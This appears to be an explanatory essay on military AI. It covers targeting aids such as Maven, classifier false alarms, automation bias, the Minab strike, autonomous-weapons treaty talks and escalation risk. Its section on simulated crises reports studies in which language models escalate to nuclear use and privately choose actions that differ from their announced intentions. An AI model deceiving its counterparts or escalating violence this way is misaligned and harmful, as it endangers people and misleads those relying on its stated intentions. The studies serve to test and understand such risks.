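Maven, which the software company Palantir supplies to the US military, is a decision-support system. It combines satellite images with other intelligence to point out possible targets. A person then decides whether to attack them, whereas an autonomous weapon attacks without a person making that decision.

The *Rolling text* (2025) from the UN's Group of Governmental Experts on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems (GGE on LAWS) uses nearly the same definition. Under this definition, a weapon can be autonomous even if a person set the parameters of the target beforehand. For example, an officer who sends a drone to attack any tank in a valley before noon has used an autonomous weapon, because the software decides which vehicles are tanks.

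### One attack, step by step

Imagine a drone looking for missile launchers. Its camera records a long vehicle under some trees (sensing). Software compares the vehicle with the pictures it learned from and gives a 90% score for "launcher" (classification). A person or a rule then determines whether to attack (decision), the drone dives (strike), and somebody or something checks the result (assessment). The opportunities for a person to step in depend on the kind of system:

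| Step | Software that suggests targets | Drone that steers itself at the end | Autonomous weapon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the attack | Staff choose the data and the kinds of target | An operator chooses where to search | A commander sets target types, area and time limit |
| Sensing | Analysts can ask for newer images | The operator watches the video | Perhaps nobody is watching |
| Classification | Analysts can check other intelligence | The operator identifies the target | Software only |
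| Decision | A commander approves or rejects | The operator marks the target | Software only |
| Strike | Depends on the weapon | The operator can abort if the radio link works | A person can abort if there is a link |
| Assessment | Analysts | The operator, often with a second drone | Software, or people later |

Errors accumulate. If each of the first four steps after launch independently goes right 95% of the time, the whole attack goes right only 81% of the time. An error in the last step can also restart the sequence. If the software wrongly reports that a "launcher" survived, the next drone attacks the same farm truck.

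### How a good classifier raises mostly false alarms

Suppose a system surveys 10,000 objects, of which 100 are lawful targets. It flags 95% of the targets, but also 5% of the other objects. That gives 95 correct alarms and 495 false ones, so only 16% of the alarms are correct, even though the system's maker could truthfully advertise it as 95% accurate.

The rarer lawful targets are, the larger the share of alarms that are false. If only 10 of the 10,000 objects were lawful targets, about 2% of the alarms would be correct. Results from a test range where half the vehicles are tanks are therefore a poor guide to how the same software will perform in a city. For 90% of alarms to be correct in the original example, the software would have to wrongly flag only about 0.1% of the other objects, down from 5%.

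A second classifier helps if its errors are independent of the first's. Attacking only what both flag would then leave about 90 true alarms and 25 false ones. But if their errors had a correlation of 0.39, the average Kohli measured among language models, about 208 false alarms would remain.

Human review is the remaining check. If reviewers approve every real target and reject 90% of the false alarms, the force still attacks about 50 wrong objects along with the 95 right ones. If they reject only 60%, it attacks 198 wrong objects, more than twice the number of right ones.

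How many nominations reviewers reject depends partly on how long they have for each. At 1,000 nominations a day, one reviewer working around the clock would have 86 seconds for each, and one working an eight-hour shift would have 29. Thirty reviewers working eight-hour shifts would have over 14 minutes for each, so an army can give reviewers more time if it is willing to pay for more of them.

### Why reviewers agree with the machine

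Automation bias is the tendency to rely on a computer's output instead of checking it. It leads people to act on wrong advice and to overlook problems that the computer did not flag.

In a 1999 experiment by Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick, students monitored gauges in a simple flight simulator. Half had a computer aid that was usually right, and the experimenters told them the gauges were always right. When the aid missed an event, those students caught it only 59% of the time, compared with 97% for students with no aid. When the aid gave a wrong instruction, they followed it about 65% of the time, although the gauges contradicted it. Later experiments by the same group found that adding a second crew member didn't reduce the errors, but holding people accountable for accuracy did.

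In a test closer to targeting, published in 2024, Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to identify aircraft as friendly or hostile, with advice from a human analyst or an AI. People who knew a little about AI tended to trust it too much, while those who knew more were better calibrated. The participants were members of the public at a screen. Trained officers might do better, or they might do worse when tired and under fire. The experiments are good evidence that a human reviewer isn't an independent check by default, but they don't show what the rejection rate would be in a real headquarters.

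### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

The clearest military case predates modern AI. In March 2003, a US Patriot air-defence battery in Kuwait shot down a British Tornado returning from Iraq, killing both crew. The battery's computer had classified the plane as an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radars. The Tornado's identification signal was not working, and the battery's operators, who thought they were under attack, had about a minute to decide whether to fire.

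A British board of inquiry found that the crew's training had focused on reacting to generic threats and didn't teach them to recognise false alarms. If the crew had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the plane as it changed course. On 2 April, the Patriot system also mistook a US Navy F/A-18 for a missile, and Patriots shot it down, killing the pilot.

The Pentagon's Defense Science Board reported in 2005 that the Patriot system was largely automatic and that the army had trained its operators to trust it. The Board added that coalition aircraft had flown 41,000 sorties past some 60 Patriot units, which gave the software millions of chances to misjudge a friendly plane. Patriots fired at nine Iraqi missiles and two friendly planes during the war, so friendly planes made up almost a fifth of the targets. This is the false-alarm problem again, because there were very few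 real threats among many harmless objects.

The automation was there for a good reason, though, because if an anti-radiation missile is real, a crew that waits to be certain may die. Speed is easier to justify in missile defence than anywhere else in war, since a strike on a building, for example, seldom has to happen within a minute. But even in missile defence, speed brings the danger of escalation between states.

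### Drones in Ukraine

Radio jamming makes most remotely piloted drones in Ukraine miss. To counter this, terminal guidance lets the operator mark a target on the video, and software then steers the drone over the last few hundred metres even if the radio link fails. Kateryna Bondar of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, reported in 2025 that autonomous guidance raised the share of drones that reach their targets from 10–20% to around 70–80%. Her report drew on interviews, and nobody outside the war can check the figure.

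A drone of this type isn't an autonomous weapon as long as a person picks the target. But the hit rate measures how often the drone reaches the object the operator marked, not whether that object was a lawful target. The software could also lose track of a truck when a bus passes in front of it, and follow the bus instead. The technology exists to guide the drone when its link to the operator fails, so the operator often loses the ability to abort just as the software takes over.

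Accounts differ on how far armies have gone beyond this. The International Committee of the Red Cross's *A Key Opportunity to Prevent the Development of Unacceptable Autonomous Weapons* (2026) describes autonomous weapons as already here and spreading fast. ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) cites activists who report that drones able to strike independently have been used in a few places, but not widely. Part of the disagreement is probably about definitions, since adding a list of permitted targets to a drone that can already track a vehicle is largely a software change.

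### Maven and the Minab school

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the US-Israeli war on Iran, two Tomahawk cruise missiles hit a primary school in Minab, southern Iran, killing at least 123 children. A UN mission reported 157 deaths in total and found grounds to believe the strike was a war crime, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026).

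That count of children comes from a Bloomberg investigation, which Erfan (2026) summarised in a partisan newsletter article, *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children*. Bloomberg cited officials involved in an internal Pentagon review, who blamed flawed intelligence, outdated satellite images, staffing cuts and too much reliance on AI. According to EconoTimes, Bloomberg also reported that Maven had recommended the school site as a target. The newsletter's headline goes too far, because the Pentagon has not publicly blamed anything.

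Outlook India reported in *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (2026) that Palantir says there is no evidence its software was at fault. David Petraeus, a retired US general, believes that a human made the final decision. Maven reportedly ran Anthropic's model Claude at the time, and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in June that he did not know what role, if any, Claude had in the strike (The Next Web, 2026).

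By 26 November, the Pentagon had not released the findings of an investigation that could settle the matter (Newsweek, *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI*, 2026). It began the investigation in March and interviewed service members who took part in the strike, but delayed a review of the intelligence, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike*, which relays a CNN report. US lawmakers demanded the findings in July, as Stewart and Ali (2026) reported in *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*.

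According to press accounts, people approved the Minab target after software suggested it, so the strike was not a failure of an autonomous weapon. It doesn't look mainly like a failure of classification either. If the images were out of date, the error began with sensing, and a more accurate classifier would have been just as wrong. The strike may show how little time anyone spent looking for newer information. Newsweek reports that Maven helped US forces strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, or about one every 86 seconds. Planners had probably prepared many of these targets earlier, and there must have been more than one reviewer, so that average doesn't measure how long each review took. But cutting the staff who check targets while the software proposes more of them makes mistakes like this one more likely. In *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon's AI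 targeting push* (Livingstone, 2026), a Ukrainian drone developer says the strike exposed a familiar danger of semi-autonomous warfare.

### What the laws of war require

International humanitarian law, the body of rules on conduct in war, makes three demands of anyone planning an attack:

- Distinction: attack only military targets, never civilians as such.
- Proportionality: don't attack if the expected harm to civilians is excessive compared with the concrete military advantage.
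- Precaution: take all feasible steps to verify the target and spare civilians, and call the attack off if it turns out to be unlawful.

The ICRC and many governments want a treaty that bans autonomous weapons that have unpredictable effects or target people, and restricts the rest. In an August working paper, the ICRC (2026) also asked states to limit the targets of the remaining weapons to "military objectives by nature". A tank qualifies, but a school becomes a military objective only if soldiers use it, and software can hardly detect that use from the building's shape.

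These proposals help most with distinction. A soldier who is surrendering or badly wounded is no longer a lawful target, and recognising this requires an understanding of behaviour that a target profile does not provide. Limits on area and time also help with proportionality, because a commander's judgement at noon about civilians in a valley may no longer be valid by evening. A large gap is that the proposals regulate only weapons that choose their own targets, so they would not have covered Minab.

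Russia maintains that existing law already governs these weapons, and the US prefers voluntary norms to a treaty, according to JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026). Existing law does apply whatever the technology, as even the GGE on LAWS has provisionally agreed. National rules can also be more detailed than a treaty and quicker to update. But the duty of precaution depends on people being able to foresee what a weapon will do, and an engineer can't tell from a general duty how predictable the weapon must be. The duty is also hard to enforce when the state that carried out a strike investigates itself and keeps the result secret.

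Some supporters of autonomy argue that it could save civilians. The roboticist Ronald Arkin has long pointed out that a robot feels no fear or anger and doesn't need to shoot first to protect itself. A US paper for the UN talks made a related argument in 2018, citing examples such as munitions that destroy themselves when they miss. The argument is serious when applied to distinction in settings where few civilians are present, such as at sea or in attacks on radars. It is weaker for proportionality, since military advantage depends on a plan that isn't available to the weapon. The ICRC replies that the most technologically advanced recent wars have brought widespread devastation and no better outcomes for civilians.

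That reply doesn't quite refute Arkin, because those wars might have been worse with cruder weapons. The better objection is that software may also increase the number of strikes. If it halves the share that hit the wrong target but lets an army make ten times as many strikes, the army will hit five times as many wrong targets.

### The treaty talks

The UN talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, which has 128 parties and works by consensus, so a single country can block a decision. In 1995 its members banned blinding lasers before armies used them widely, and the ICRC wants them to repeat that success.

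At the expert group's last session, in September 2026, US and Russian diplomats spent nearly 15 hours on the final day revising the draft, according to IANS's *US, Russia weaken UN killer-AI safeguards* (2026), which relays a Washington Post report. They removed requirements that autonomous weapons be predictable and reliable and that a human review targets identified by AI. They also removed references to traceability, which would help investigators work out how a system reached its decision. The text still describes human judgement and control as necessary for complying with the law.

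Seven countries, including Austria, Brazil and Mexico, asked the convention's review conference in November to open negotiations on a binding treaty. JURIST reported that the campaign group Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states that supported a binding instrument or were open to negotiating one. Løvold (2026), who advocates a treaty, describes the last night in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*. At about two in the morning, the draft was still a mandate to "negotiate" an instrument with prohibitions and restrictions. Russia objected, and by half past three the prohibitions had been removed and "negotiate" had been changed to "elaborate".

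The expert group has 2027 and 2028 to draft a text, and governments will decide only afterwards whether it should be binding. Swiss officials, whose ambassador chaired the conference, called this a "significant step forward". The ICRC (2026) regretted the lack of a clear mandate to negotiate.

Løvold thinks willing states should now negotiate a treaty elsewhere, as they did for landmines and cluster munitions. The US, Russia and China never joined either treaty, and five European countries near Russia decided in 2025 to leave the landmine treaty. A treaty without the main producers could still make autonomous weapons harder to sell and justify, but it probably wouldn't determine how the largest armies use them.

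### American rules and the dispute with Anthropic

For now, national policy matters more than international rules, including in Europe, where the EU's AI Act exempts military AI. The main US policy is Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, last revised in 2023. It requires weapons to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but it doesn't require a person to approve each attack. Senior officials must review many autonomous weapons before development and again before use.

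On 5 June 2026 President Trump signed *National Security Presidential Memorandum 11*, which gave the Pentagon 90 days to update the directive and told it to review the new version annually. The deadline fell in early September, but the Pentagon had not released a revision by late that month, IANS reported. The Pentagon is also planning an Autonomous Warfare Command, and a memo from early December sets near-term deadlines for it (Vincent, 2026, *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*).

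The June memorandum also bears on a dispute over who may limit the military's use of AI. Anthropic had asked the Pentagon for assurances that it would not use Claude for autonomous weapons or for mass surveillance of Americans. The government refused any restrictions, and the Pentagon designated the company a supply-chain risk. The memorandum orders agencies to end contracts with AI companies that want to limit how the government uses their products (Crowell & Moring, *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI and Streamline Procurement*, 2026). It also bars companies from disabling models already in use (Constantin, *Trump signs memo putting 'most advanced AI' into military hands*, 2026).

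In August a federal court in California found that a parallel designation, under a different law, was unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech. But on 25 September an appeals court upheld the Pentagon's designation two to one, accepting the argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was a security risk. In October Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, and the ruling still stood in mid-November, according to the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026).

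The government reasonably argues that a private company shouldn't decide which lawful operations an army may carry out, or be able to switch off its tools during one. But a supplier knows where its model is unreliable, and an army that punishes suppliers for setting limits will probably hear less about those weaknesses. A contract is also a weak safeguard. Amodei did not know how the military had used Claude at Minab, and a contractual ban on autonomous weapons would have allowed any use in which a human made the final decision.

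### Limits built into the weapon

Engineers can build some limits into a weapon whatever the outcome of the Geneva talks or court cases. The GGE on LAWS listed several in the 2025 draft, including limits on target types, area, duration and the number of attacks a weapon may make by itself.

Limits on a mission's area and duration reduce the number of harmless objects the software could misjudge. Suppose two civilian trucks an hour cross the search area and the software mistakes 5% of them for launchers. On average, it would make 0.1 mistakes in a one-hour mission and 2.4 in a 24-hour mission. Doubling both the time and the area would roughly quadruple the number of mistakes. A cap on the number of attacks limits the damage when the software is wrong about everything, for example because of a bad update.

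Abort functions are less dependable than they sound. The draft asked states to ensure that people can deactivate a weapon in time "and/or" that it can destroy or disable itself, so a timer alone might meet the requirement. Operators can't stop a weapon by radio while the enemy is jamming the signal, so how it behaves after losing contact matters more. The safest default is to break off the attack, but armies resist this because it lets the enemy stop an attack easily by jamming.

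Testing has to include an enemy who tries to deceive the system. In *Four Battlegrounds* (2023), Paul Scharre, a former US Army Ranger, describes a trial in which engineers spent six days teaching a detection system to recognise Marines. Eight Marines then tried to reach it undetected. Two somersaulted for 300 metres, two hid under a cardboard box and one dressed as a fir tree, and the system detected none of the eight. The trial was small and informal, and it showed missed targets, not false alarms. But an army that responds by adjusting its software to flag more boxes and trees will get more false alarms, and some of those will be people wrongly identified as targets.

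Directive 3000.09 already calls for tests against adversaries who adapt and use realistic countermeasures, while the UN draft called only for realistic simulations of operational use. Even a good test can cover only the countermeasures its testers thought of, so passing one is a better reason to trust a weapon against warships in open water than against trucks in a town.

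## Escalation between military AI systems

An automated weapon that fires at the wrong object may kill a few people. If the object belongs to a country whose weapons are also automated, the mistake can start an exchange of fire that neither government chose. Paul Scharre calls this a flash war, after the stock market's flash crash of 2010. He pointed out in Foreign Policy (2018) that battlefields have no equivalent of the circuit breakers that stock markets use in such moments.

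No war has started this way, but militaries are under pressure to automate. Scharre told 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation, that armed forces have to speed up because their rivals do. The interviewer, Rodriguez, quoted Robert Work, a former US deputy defence secretary, who wondered how the US would respond to competitors whose machines made bad decisions but made them faster.

### From one signal to an exchange

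Suppose a patrol drone from one country, North, loses its satellite link and drifts into another, South. South's air-defence software classifies the drone as the start of an attack and shoots it down. North's software detects a radar lock and the loss of the drone, and fires at the radar. Both systems did what their designers intended, and the leaders of both countries may not yet know that anything has happened.

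How far this goes depends on how strongly each side responds. Let North answer every hostile act with a times the force it believes it received, and South with b times. If North's first act has size 1, South answers with b, North with ab, South with ab², and so on, so each full round multiplies the force by ab. This product works like the reproduction number R in a cascade. Above 1 the exchange grows, and below 1 it dies out after the two sides have used a total force of

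(1 + b)/(1 − ab)

The physicist Lewis Fry Richardson used related equations for arms races in the 1930s.

| North's response (a) | South's response (b) | Change per round | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.9 | × 0.81 | Dies out |
| 1.2 | 0.7 | × 0.84 | Dies out |
| 1.2 | 0.9 | × 1.08 | Grows |
| 0.9, but overestimates South's acts by 20% | 0.9, but overestimates North's acts by 20% | × 1.17 | Grows |

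One restrained side can end the exchange even if the other overreacts, but the exchange can still escalate when both are restrained if they misread each other. If both overestimate the other's attacks by 20%, each response is 1.08 times the one before, although both countries mean to hit back with less than they received. After 60 responses the force has grown a hundredfold. At one response a day that takes two months, long enough for presidents to telephone each other, but at one every ten seconds it takes ten minutes. If human analysts cut the overestimate to 10%, each response would be 0.99 times the last and the exchange would fade, though very slowly.

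The model leaves out deterrence, the possibility that a forceful response frightens the other side into stopping. Its ten-second cycle is believable for jamming, cyberattacks or air defence but not for an invasion, because ships and missiles take time to arrive. The first use of a nuclear weapon would also be an abrupt jump in escalation, which a multiplier of 1.08 can't represent.

### Why a market halt is a poor guide

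In 2010 the futures exchange could pause trading for five seconds because every order went through its computers. No comparable system can pause fighting between two armies. The UN Security Council can demand a ceasefire, but it takes far longer to act, and any one of five nuclear-armed countries can veto the demand. Unlike a trading pause, which treats buyers and sellers alike, a pause in fighting helps whichever side needs time to reload or move its launchers, so the other side has a reason to refuse.

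Secrecy increases the risk of escalation. US regulators reconstructed the flash crash from trading records, but an army won't tell its enemy what its software treats as an attack, because the enemy could then stay just below the threshold. Each country can therefore test its own system thoroughly and still not know how it will behave against the other's.

Some traders also deceive markets, as the London trader did with his fake sell orders, but that is illegal, whereas fooling an enemy's sensors is an ordinary part of war. A third country could fake an attack to try to provoke two automated forces into fighting each other.

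A country can still limit its own systems without other countries' agreement. It could let its air-defence software shoot down incoming missiles but require a person to approve any strike on the launcher across the border. If one side never strikes back automatically, the automatic exchange ends there, whatever the other side's software does. However, the launcher may fire again while the person decides.

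### Language models in simulated crises

Most of the evidence on how AI behaves in a crisis comes from games in which language models play national leaders. An air-defence computer does a different job, so the games are better evidence about AI advisers than about a ten-second exchange of fire.

*Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) simulated eight imaginary countries, all run by copies of the same model, which chose among 27 actions over 14 turns. Each action had a score, from −2 for de-escalation to 60 for nuclear escalation. Five models each played three scenarios ten times. In the scenario that began without a conflict, GPT-3.5's average score rose from about 10 to 26 over the game. GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 chose nuclear actions about 0.2% of the time, and GPT-4 and Claude 2 chose none. A version of GPT-4 without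 safety training chose them about 7% of the time, once with the explanation "We have it! Let's use it." These models are long obsolete, and most of the increases in score were too small to rule out chance.

In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) ran 21 games with newer models. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of two nuclear powers. On every turn, both sides announced an intention and privately chose an action from a ladder of 30 options. The action could differ from the announced intention. In 95% of the games, at least one side used tactical nuclear weapons, the smaller kind meant for the battlefield. No model chose any of the eight options that involved a concession.

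GPT-5.2 used tactical nuclear weapons in 17% of its open-ended games, all of which it lost or played against itself, but in every game with a deadline. Payne acknowledges that the deadlines came with particular scenarios, so he can't fully separate their effects. His games also cast doubt on deterrence, at least among these models, because opponents de-escalated after only 25% of the 268 nuclear threats and attacks.

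The accidents in Payne's experiment are the part closest to a flash war. The game occasionally replaced a player's move with a more aggressive one and told only that player, so the opponent had no way to know that the escalation was unintended. GPT-5.2 reached all-out nuclear war twice, both times because an accident escalated a lesser move, while Gemini chose it deliberately once.

League and Dawson (2026), in *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, expected similar results from their own game but didn't get them. Two nuclear-armed countries with a border dispute avoided war, even after the researchers gave one of them new tactical nuclear weapons. Nuclear weapons were used only after that country was ordered to settle the dispute on its own terms. League and Dawson suspect that the objective drives escalation. Panda and Reddie (2026), in *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate*,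 blame training data full of writing about coercion and deterrence. Both explanations could be right, and a few runs of each version of the game aren't enough to choose between them. RUSI's *AI Will Not Start Nuclear War* describes another set of simulations, in which nuclear use usually stayed limited and most conflicts ended in stalemates, pauses or bargaining.

*The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026), the largest test, used single multiple-choice questions instead of whole games and collected about 380,000 answers from eight models. In crisis scenarios, every model recommended using nuclear weapons in less than 2% of answers, but recommended nuclear threats in 8% to 22%.

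That looks far lower than Payne's 95%, but part of the gap comes from measuring per decision rather than per game. His games averaged about 31 decisions, counting both players. At a 2% chance per decision, nearly half of such games would include nuclear use, even if the crisis never got worse.

The models were also inconsistent. Jensen and colleagues asked every question five times, and all five answers agreed on only 43% of the crisis questions. On 24%, a model chose a nuclear threat or strike in some runs and a milder option in others.

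The language a model works in can also affect its advice. *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (Touchent, 2026) asked nine models to advise a nuclear power facing a defenceless opponent. When the country was already winning, Claude Sonnet 4.6 recommended a launch in 40% of runs in English and none in Japanese. When an English prompt told it which language to reason in, it recommended a launch in 93% of runs when reasoning in English and 37% when reasoning in Japanese. The study presented the choice as a board game and deliberately left out mention of human suffering, so the rates are not forecasts. But they suggest that an army that tests a model in one language knows little about its advice in another.

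### Are people any better?

People also escalate in wargames. The European Leadership Network's *Play to prevent* (2025) cites Proud Prophet, a 1983 US wargame that ended in a simulated nuclear exchange and helped persuade officials that they couldn't control nuclear escalation. Without a human comparison, a high rate of nuclear use by AI systems may show only that the game encourages it.

Lamparth, Corso and colleagues (2024), in *Human vs. Machine*, compared human experts with language models in a simulated US–China crisis without nuclear options. They had 214 national security experts play in 48 teams, then simulated teams with three OpenAI models. Of 21 possible actions, GPT-3.5 chose 16 about as often as the experts did, GPT-4 chose 10 and GPT-4o chose 9. The models chose to hold fire unless fired upon more often than the experts did, but GPT-4 and GPT-4o also more often let an AI weapon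 handle targeting. Telling the models that the players were pacifists or "aggressive sociopaths" made no significant difference, which is a concern for anyone hoping to use a model as a stand-in for a particular foreign leader.

Jensen and colleagues had no human answers to compare with the models' answers, so it is unclear whether the newer models are more aggressive than experts. Simulated play can show that a model's advice flips depending on the deadline, objective or language, and the tests are cheap enough to repeat thousands of times. Simulations can't give the probability of war, because real leaders have allies, rivals in their own cabinet and families in the target area, and their staff can ask for another satellite pass.

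Another problem is that Rivera and colleagues used GPT-3.5 to narrate the consequences of every turn, so the narration may have caused some of the escalation. Matlin (2026), in *Position*, lists this kind of escalation among five ways such games fail. He argues that nobody should use the games for doctrine or policy without an auditable safety case, and that their proper use today is to stress-test AI advisers.

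### Warning, advice and launch

In nuclear command, an AI system could help detect an attack, advise on the response or have the authority to launch. A country can accept the first use and forbid the last, though people often discuss all three as if they were the same.

Systems that warn of nuclear launches are already partly automated. The US is modernising its nuclear command systems, and Agahi (2026) thinks AI could improve how they process, check and present information about possible launches (*Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis*). The main danger is that a false alarm could look convincing.

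Advice is harder to regulate, because an AI system can influence a nuclear decision without being connected to nuclear forces. A tool for conventional targeting might recommend bombing a radar that also detects nuclear missiles, and the enemy might take the loss of that radar as the start of a nuclear attack. In *The AI Doomsday Machine Is Closer to Reality Than You Think*, Hirsh (2025) reports experts' concern that conventional and nuclear decisions are becoming harder to separate. Jon Wolfsthal of the Federation of American Scientists told him that the Pentagon seemed to have no standing guidance on AI in nuclear command.

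Governments reject automatic nuclear launch more readily than any other military use of AI. Even the Soviet Union's Perimeter system, built to retaliate if an attack killed the leadership, left the last step to officers in a bunker. But automating launch still has some appeal. Payne cites experiments by Joshua Schwartz and Michael Horowitz in which automation could make a nuclear threat more credible because it reduced human control.

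### The false alarm of 1983

Shortly after midnight on 26 September 1983, a new Soviet satellite system reported that the US had launched a missile, and then four more. Stanislav Petrov, the duty officer, had minutes to tell his superiors whether the attack was real. He reported a malfunction because he didn't trust the new system, ground radar showed nothing, and he thought the US would hardly begin a nuclear war with five missiles. Investigators later attributed the false alarm to sunlight reflecting off high clouds.

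Petrov's judgement is the standard example in arguments that a person should assess a sensor's warning before anyone orders a strike. He used knowledge of American strategy that the satellite's computer did not have, and waiting did no harm because there were no missiles.

One case is weak evidence, though. Petrov had no authority to launch anything, and his superiors might have caught the error themselves. If the missiles had been real, his hesitation would look like negligence. Engineers could also write some of his reasoning into software, for example as a rule that treats any small launch without radar confirmation as doubtful.

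People have also made mistakes when a computer had the correct data. In July 1988 the crew of the USS Vincennes, a US cruiser in the Persian Gulf, shot down an Iranian airliner and killed 290 people. Some of the crew believed the plane was descending towards them, but the ship's computer had recorded it climbing.

### Would automation make accidental war more likely?

Supporters of AI in nuclear command argue that it can separate real threats from noise faster than people can and give a president a list of options when there would otherwise be almost no time to decide. A speaker on a Lawfare podcast counters with Cold War near misses in which automated systems failed and people chose not to escalate.

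Much of the disagreement is about how people behave once a warning system improves. Suppose a system produces four serious false alarms in a decade and officers catch 99% of them, so the expected number that get through is 0.04. Now suppose AI cuts the false alarms to one, but officers trust the better system more and catch only 90%. The expected number rises to 0.1, two and a half times the original risk. If officers still caught 99%, the risk would fall by three-quarters.

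These figures are invented, but a government should measure the real ones before installing such a system. It would have to send officers realistic false alarms, without telling them which shifts include a test, and count how many they catch. Nuclear forces have good reason to be wary of running such tests.

Whether AI lowers the risk of escalation also depends on how people use the time it saves. If software confirms a launch two minutes sooner, a president could have two more minutes to think, or planners could use the time to add another step or promise a faster response. AI that tracks submarines and mobile launchers also undercuts the benefit of better warning, because a country that fears losing its missiles in a first strike has more reason to launch them early.

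Better sensors with no automatic response probably lower the risk of accidental war, and faster responses probably raise it, but armed forces tend to buy the two together.

### Agreements between states

The most widely accepted measure is a promise to keep any use of nuclear weapons under human control. According to Jensen and colleagues, seven of the nine nuclear-armed states have made this promise in some form, all except Israel and North Korea. Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed the principle together in November 2024. But Perry World House's *Emerging Technology Pathways to Risk Reduction and the Global Nuclear Landscape* (2026) notes that governments have not yet formally committed to keeping launch decisions out of AI's hands.

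The promise is also vague, since a president who approves an AI system's recommendation within 30 seconds has kept it. The Arms Control Association's *AI and Nuclear Command* (2026) says the remaining task is to turn the principle into operational safeguards. One safeguard might be a rule that any AI assessment sent to a decision-maker must come with the original sensor data and a second, independent source.

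Hotlines let leaders explain an accident, which the players in Payne's game had no reliable way to do. Washington and Moscow have had one since 1963. A hotline works only if somebody answers, and in February 2023 China declined a call from the US defence secretary after the US shot down a Chinese balloon. A hotline is also too slow for a ten-minute exchange unless both leaders can order their systems to stop. *IST at STRATCOM* (Cortino, 2026) discusses work on AI in nuclear command by the Institute for Security and Technology, which has also proposed CATALINK, a global crisis-communications system meant to be more resilient.

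Incident agreements set rules for encounters in peacetime. In 1972 the US and the Soviet Union agreed to stop dangerous manoeuvres by their ships and aircraft at sea, and their navies met regularly to discuss complaints. In 2021 Scharre and Horowitz proposed a similar agreement for autonomous systems, which remains a proposal. It could require an armed drone boat, for example, to keep a set distance from foreign warships and to mark itself as unmanned.

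Advance notice prevents one side from mistaking a test for an attack. A 1988 agreement requires the United States and Russia to notify each other of long-range ballistic missile launches at least a day ahead. Countries could also give notice of large exercises with autonomous weapons near a border. However, a software update may change a weapon's behaviour more than any exercise does, and armies are unlikely to announce updates.

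All of this depends on international politics, which went badly for nuclear arms control in 2026. New START, the last treaty limiting US and Russian strategic nuclear forces, expired in February without a successor, and the review conference of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty ended in May without an agreed document. Perry World House still considers AI one of the more promising subjects for nuclear cooperation, partly because concern about it is already bringing governments together. It also thinks the usual objection that the technology changes too fast for agreements is overstated, since armed forces take years to absorb new technology.

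The harder objection is that an agreement would be difficult to verify. Inspectors can count missile silos in satellite images, but a remotely piloted drone and an autonomous one may look identical and differ only in software, which the owner can replace after the inspectors leave. Showing inspectors the code would also show them how to defeat the weapon. Perry World House points out that much of this technology has commercial origins, so an agreement could refer to standards and tests that are already public in some cases. That would help states agree on what counts as good testing, but it wouldn't prove which software a drone is running.

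Rules about visible behaviour avoid most of this problem. If a treaty requires unmanned boats to stay two kilometres from foreign warships, a warship's crew can check compliance with their own radar, regardless of whether a person or a program is steering the boat. Such rules can't govern decisions made inside a nuclear command bunker, where other states have to trust a promise of human control or rely on the evidence that the state making it chooses to show.

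## How AI changes what people read, share and believe

False information usually does its damage more slowly than a missile or a power failure, and the damage depends on what people do. Someone has to produce a false story, a platform or a friend has to pass it on, and some of the people who see it have to believe it and act on it, for instance by staying home on election day. AI has made false stories much cheaper to produce, but researchers disagree about how much it changes the other steps.

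### Cheap fakes and old tricks

People can now make convincing fakes with little skill. Bengio and colleagues cite a study in which listeners mistook AI voice clones for the real speaker 80% of the time. AI-written text can also persuade people. *LLM-generated messages can persuade humans on policy issues* (Bai, Voelkel and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments with 4,829 people, in which reading an AI-written message shifted opinions even on an assault weapons ban.

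AI-generated material makes up only about 1% of the content flagged as misleading on social media, according to Bengio and colleagues. The true share may be higher, because fact-checkers can't always recognise AI-generated content. But people can mislead others without AI, for example by putting a false caption on a real photograph, and distributing a story often costs more than producing it.

### How false news spreads

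The best-known study of how people share news is *The spread of true and false news online* (2018), by Soroush Vosoughi, Deb Roy and Sinan Aral. They traced about 126,000 stories that fact-checkers had investigated and that spread on Twitter between 2006 and 2017. Users were 70% more likely to repost a false story than a true one, and true stories took about six times as long as false ones to reach 1,500 people. Automated accounts spread both kinds about equally, so the difference came from human users.

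Jonas Juul and Johan Ugander (2021) narrowed this finding. They compared true and false stories that had reached the same number of people and found that both had spread in almost the same pattern, although false stories were more contagious. The sample also leaves out most ordinary news, which nobody fact-checks, so it can't show that false news spreads more than true news in general.

A slightly more contagious story can still spread much further. If each share of a true story leads to 0.9 further shares on average, the branching model predicts 10 shares in total. If each share of a false story leads to 0.95 further shares, the model predicts 20.

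Exposure is very uneven, however. Nir Grinberg and colleagues (2019) found that 1% of American voters on Twitter accounted for 80% of exposures to fake news sources during the 2016 election. *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy* (Schroeder, Cha and colleagues, 2026) reports that 1% of users saw 70% of the content from Russia's Twitter campaign that year, and that researchers detected no effect on opinions or turnout. These figures cover only Twitter and may not hold for private messaging groups or television.

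### AI swarms: what exists and what is a forecast

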